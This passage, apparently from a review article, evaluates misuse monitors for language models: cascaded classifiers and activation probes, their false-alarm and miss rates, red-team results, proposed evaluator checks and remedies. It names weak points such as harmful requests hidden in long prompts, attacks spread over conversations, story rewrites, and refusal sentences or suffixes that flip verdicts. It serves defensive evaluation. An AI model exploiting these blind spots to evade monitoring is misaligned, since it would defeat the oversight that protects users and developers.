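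Only about one in 110 of the exchanges that the probe passed to the second stage would have ended in a refusal. In a cascade, a first stage that reacts to alarming words mostly wastes computing power instead of blocking users. This helps because the probe flagged harmless science requests more often than the separate classifiers did. But the second stage can't catch what the first stage misses. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's two-stage system goes further, using a first classifier that only checks whether the text is about biology.

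The cascade accounts for little of the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%, because the researchers' version of the earlier design already refused only 0.073% of production traffic.

Paid testers found one serious weakness in the new system in about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, but no method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. An earlier two-stage system without a probe had shown five weaknesses in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal one weakness or none about half the time, so the numbers don't show that the new system is harder to break. The paid testers also failed to find a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme found some, using automated tools and considerable effort.

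*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* breaks down errors in more detail for cyberattack requests to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers compared simple linear probes with a new design that scores short windows of text and takes the highest score. They also asked Gemini 2.5 Flash itself to classify the prompts.

| Test prompts | Error | Simple probe | New probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
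| Ordinary short prompts | False alarms | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | False alarms | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations | False alarms | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short attack requests | Missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests in very long prompts | Missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation | Missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
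| Known jailbreaks | Missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attack requests rewritten as stories | Missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The new probe flagged harmless security questions nearly ten times as often as ordinary prompts, so topic or vocabulary still affects it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model, did so even more. Some misses have a cause other than reliance on the wrong features. The simple probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so a short harmful request barely changes the score when it sits among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens.

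Consulting Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of prompts gave a lower error rate than either classifier alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Google used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini, but the error rates were measured on test sets, not in production. The researchers write that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to them.

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, the company Reflection AI tested its probe on attacks by an outside red team. The red team attacked the model without the probe, and 8.27% of attempts succeeded. The probe would have reduced unflagged successes to 0.56% of attempts. However, at least one successful attack would still have gone unflagged for 16 of the 88 harmful goals, down from 77 without the probe. Because the red team didn't face the probe, these results don't show how it would perform against someone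 trying to evade it. At the same threshold, the probe flagged 0.56% of harmless coding sessions but 5.7% of harmless security requests.

The commercial results partly answer the criticisms of small public guards. They show that a monitor can run on real traffic without refusing large numbers of innocent users, and that breaking it can take skilled people many hours. But each result covers a narrow area of harm, and the companies tested their own systems. The results also leave largely open which features the monitors use. The main comparisons are with other probes and language models, not with word counts. Both Google's and Reflection AI's probes also raise more false alarms on harmless text about dangerous subjects.

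### Checks an evaluator could require

Earlier experiments on classifiers suggest five checks that an evaluator could ask for before relying on a monitor.

| Check | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with a text-only baseline | The monitor uses something that word counts miss | That could be grammar, synonyms or topic instead of harm |
| Test pairs with matched vocabulary | The shared words alone don't decide the verdict | The rest of the wording may still reveal the label |
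| Insert refusals and neutral control sentences | The tested refusals flip no more verdicts than neutral sentences do | Other sentences or an optimised suffix may still work |
| Test on unseen datasets | The monitor doesn't depend on quirks of its training sources | All the datasets may share a misleading cue |
| Suppress components that respond to a suspect cue | The monitor can detect harm without them | Other components may carry the same cue |

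The first four checks need only the monitor's scores and suitable texts, so a company could allow them without releasing its model. Suppressing components requires access to the weights.

Failing a test often reveals more about a monitor than passing it. If refusal sentences flip many verdicts and neutral sentences flip few, the monitor relies on refusals. A pass only covers the sentences tested, and it is also limited by sample size. If none of 300 verdicts flips, the true flip rate could still be about 1%, and an attacker who can try hundreds of times needs only one success.

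Evaluators can learn little from these checks about the monitor's errors in use unless they also set a fixed threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting the false-alarm rate on realistic traffic and the detection rate for each kind of attack, preferably at a 1% false-alarm rate. None of the five checks replaces testing by people who can see the monitor's verdicts and adapt to them.

### Remedies and their costs

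The easiest remedy is to reset the threshold on recent harmless traffic, which takes a few hundred to a thousand prompts and no retraining. Strong evidence shows that resetting the threshold controls false alarms, but it can also reveal how little a monitor detects. On Llama 2, MTK's average detection fell from 96.5% to 57.0% when the threshold was set on real users' messages instead of Dolly.

Improving the training data means writing and labeling new examples, but it doesn't make the monitor more expensive to run. The prompt-injection probes of Kale and Vishwanath improved greatly after training on harmless look-alikes. But training on examples of one attack can reduce detection of other attacks, and sometimes of that attack too. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious examples with ones resembling the attack it had missed. On Llama 3, detection of that attack rose from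 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection of the target attack fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and the average for the others fell from 47.2% to 9.5%.

Masking the components behind a shortcut greatly reduced the effect of refusal cues in most of the guard models tested, and it adds no computation at run time, but it can't remove a shortcut that nobody has found. Turning down a suffix's largest contributions worked well on a chat model, but evidence that it works on guard models is lacking.

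Other remedies use more computing power for each request. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), from OpenAI's interpretability team, compared asking a language model about a text with probing the model's activations. The team reports that combining the two worked better than either alone and needed little training data, but the model has to process an extra question for every text. Where that takes too much computing power, the team recommends probing sparse autoencoder features rather than raw activations.

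Cascades have the best evidence from real traffic. They keep the cost per request low, but the operator has to build and maintain at least two classifiers and test them together. The benefit also depends on the classifiers making different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and a separate classifier agreed less than those of two separate classifiers, and that combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. Chang and colleagues found differences between pretraining runs, which suggests that building the two stages on models from different runs might also provide this benefit. Their evidence concerns refusals, so developers would first need to check that monitors built this way miss different attacks.
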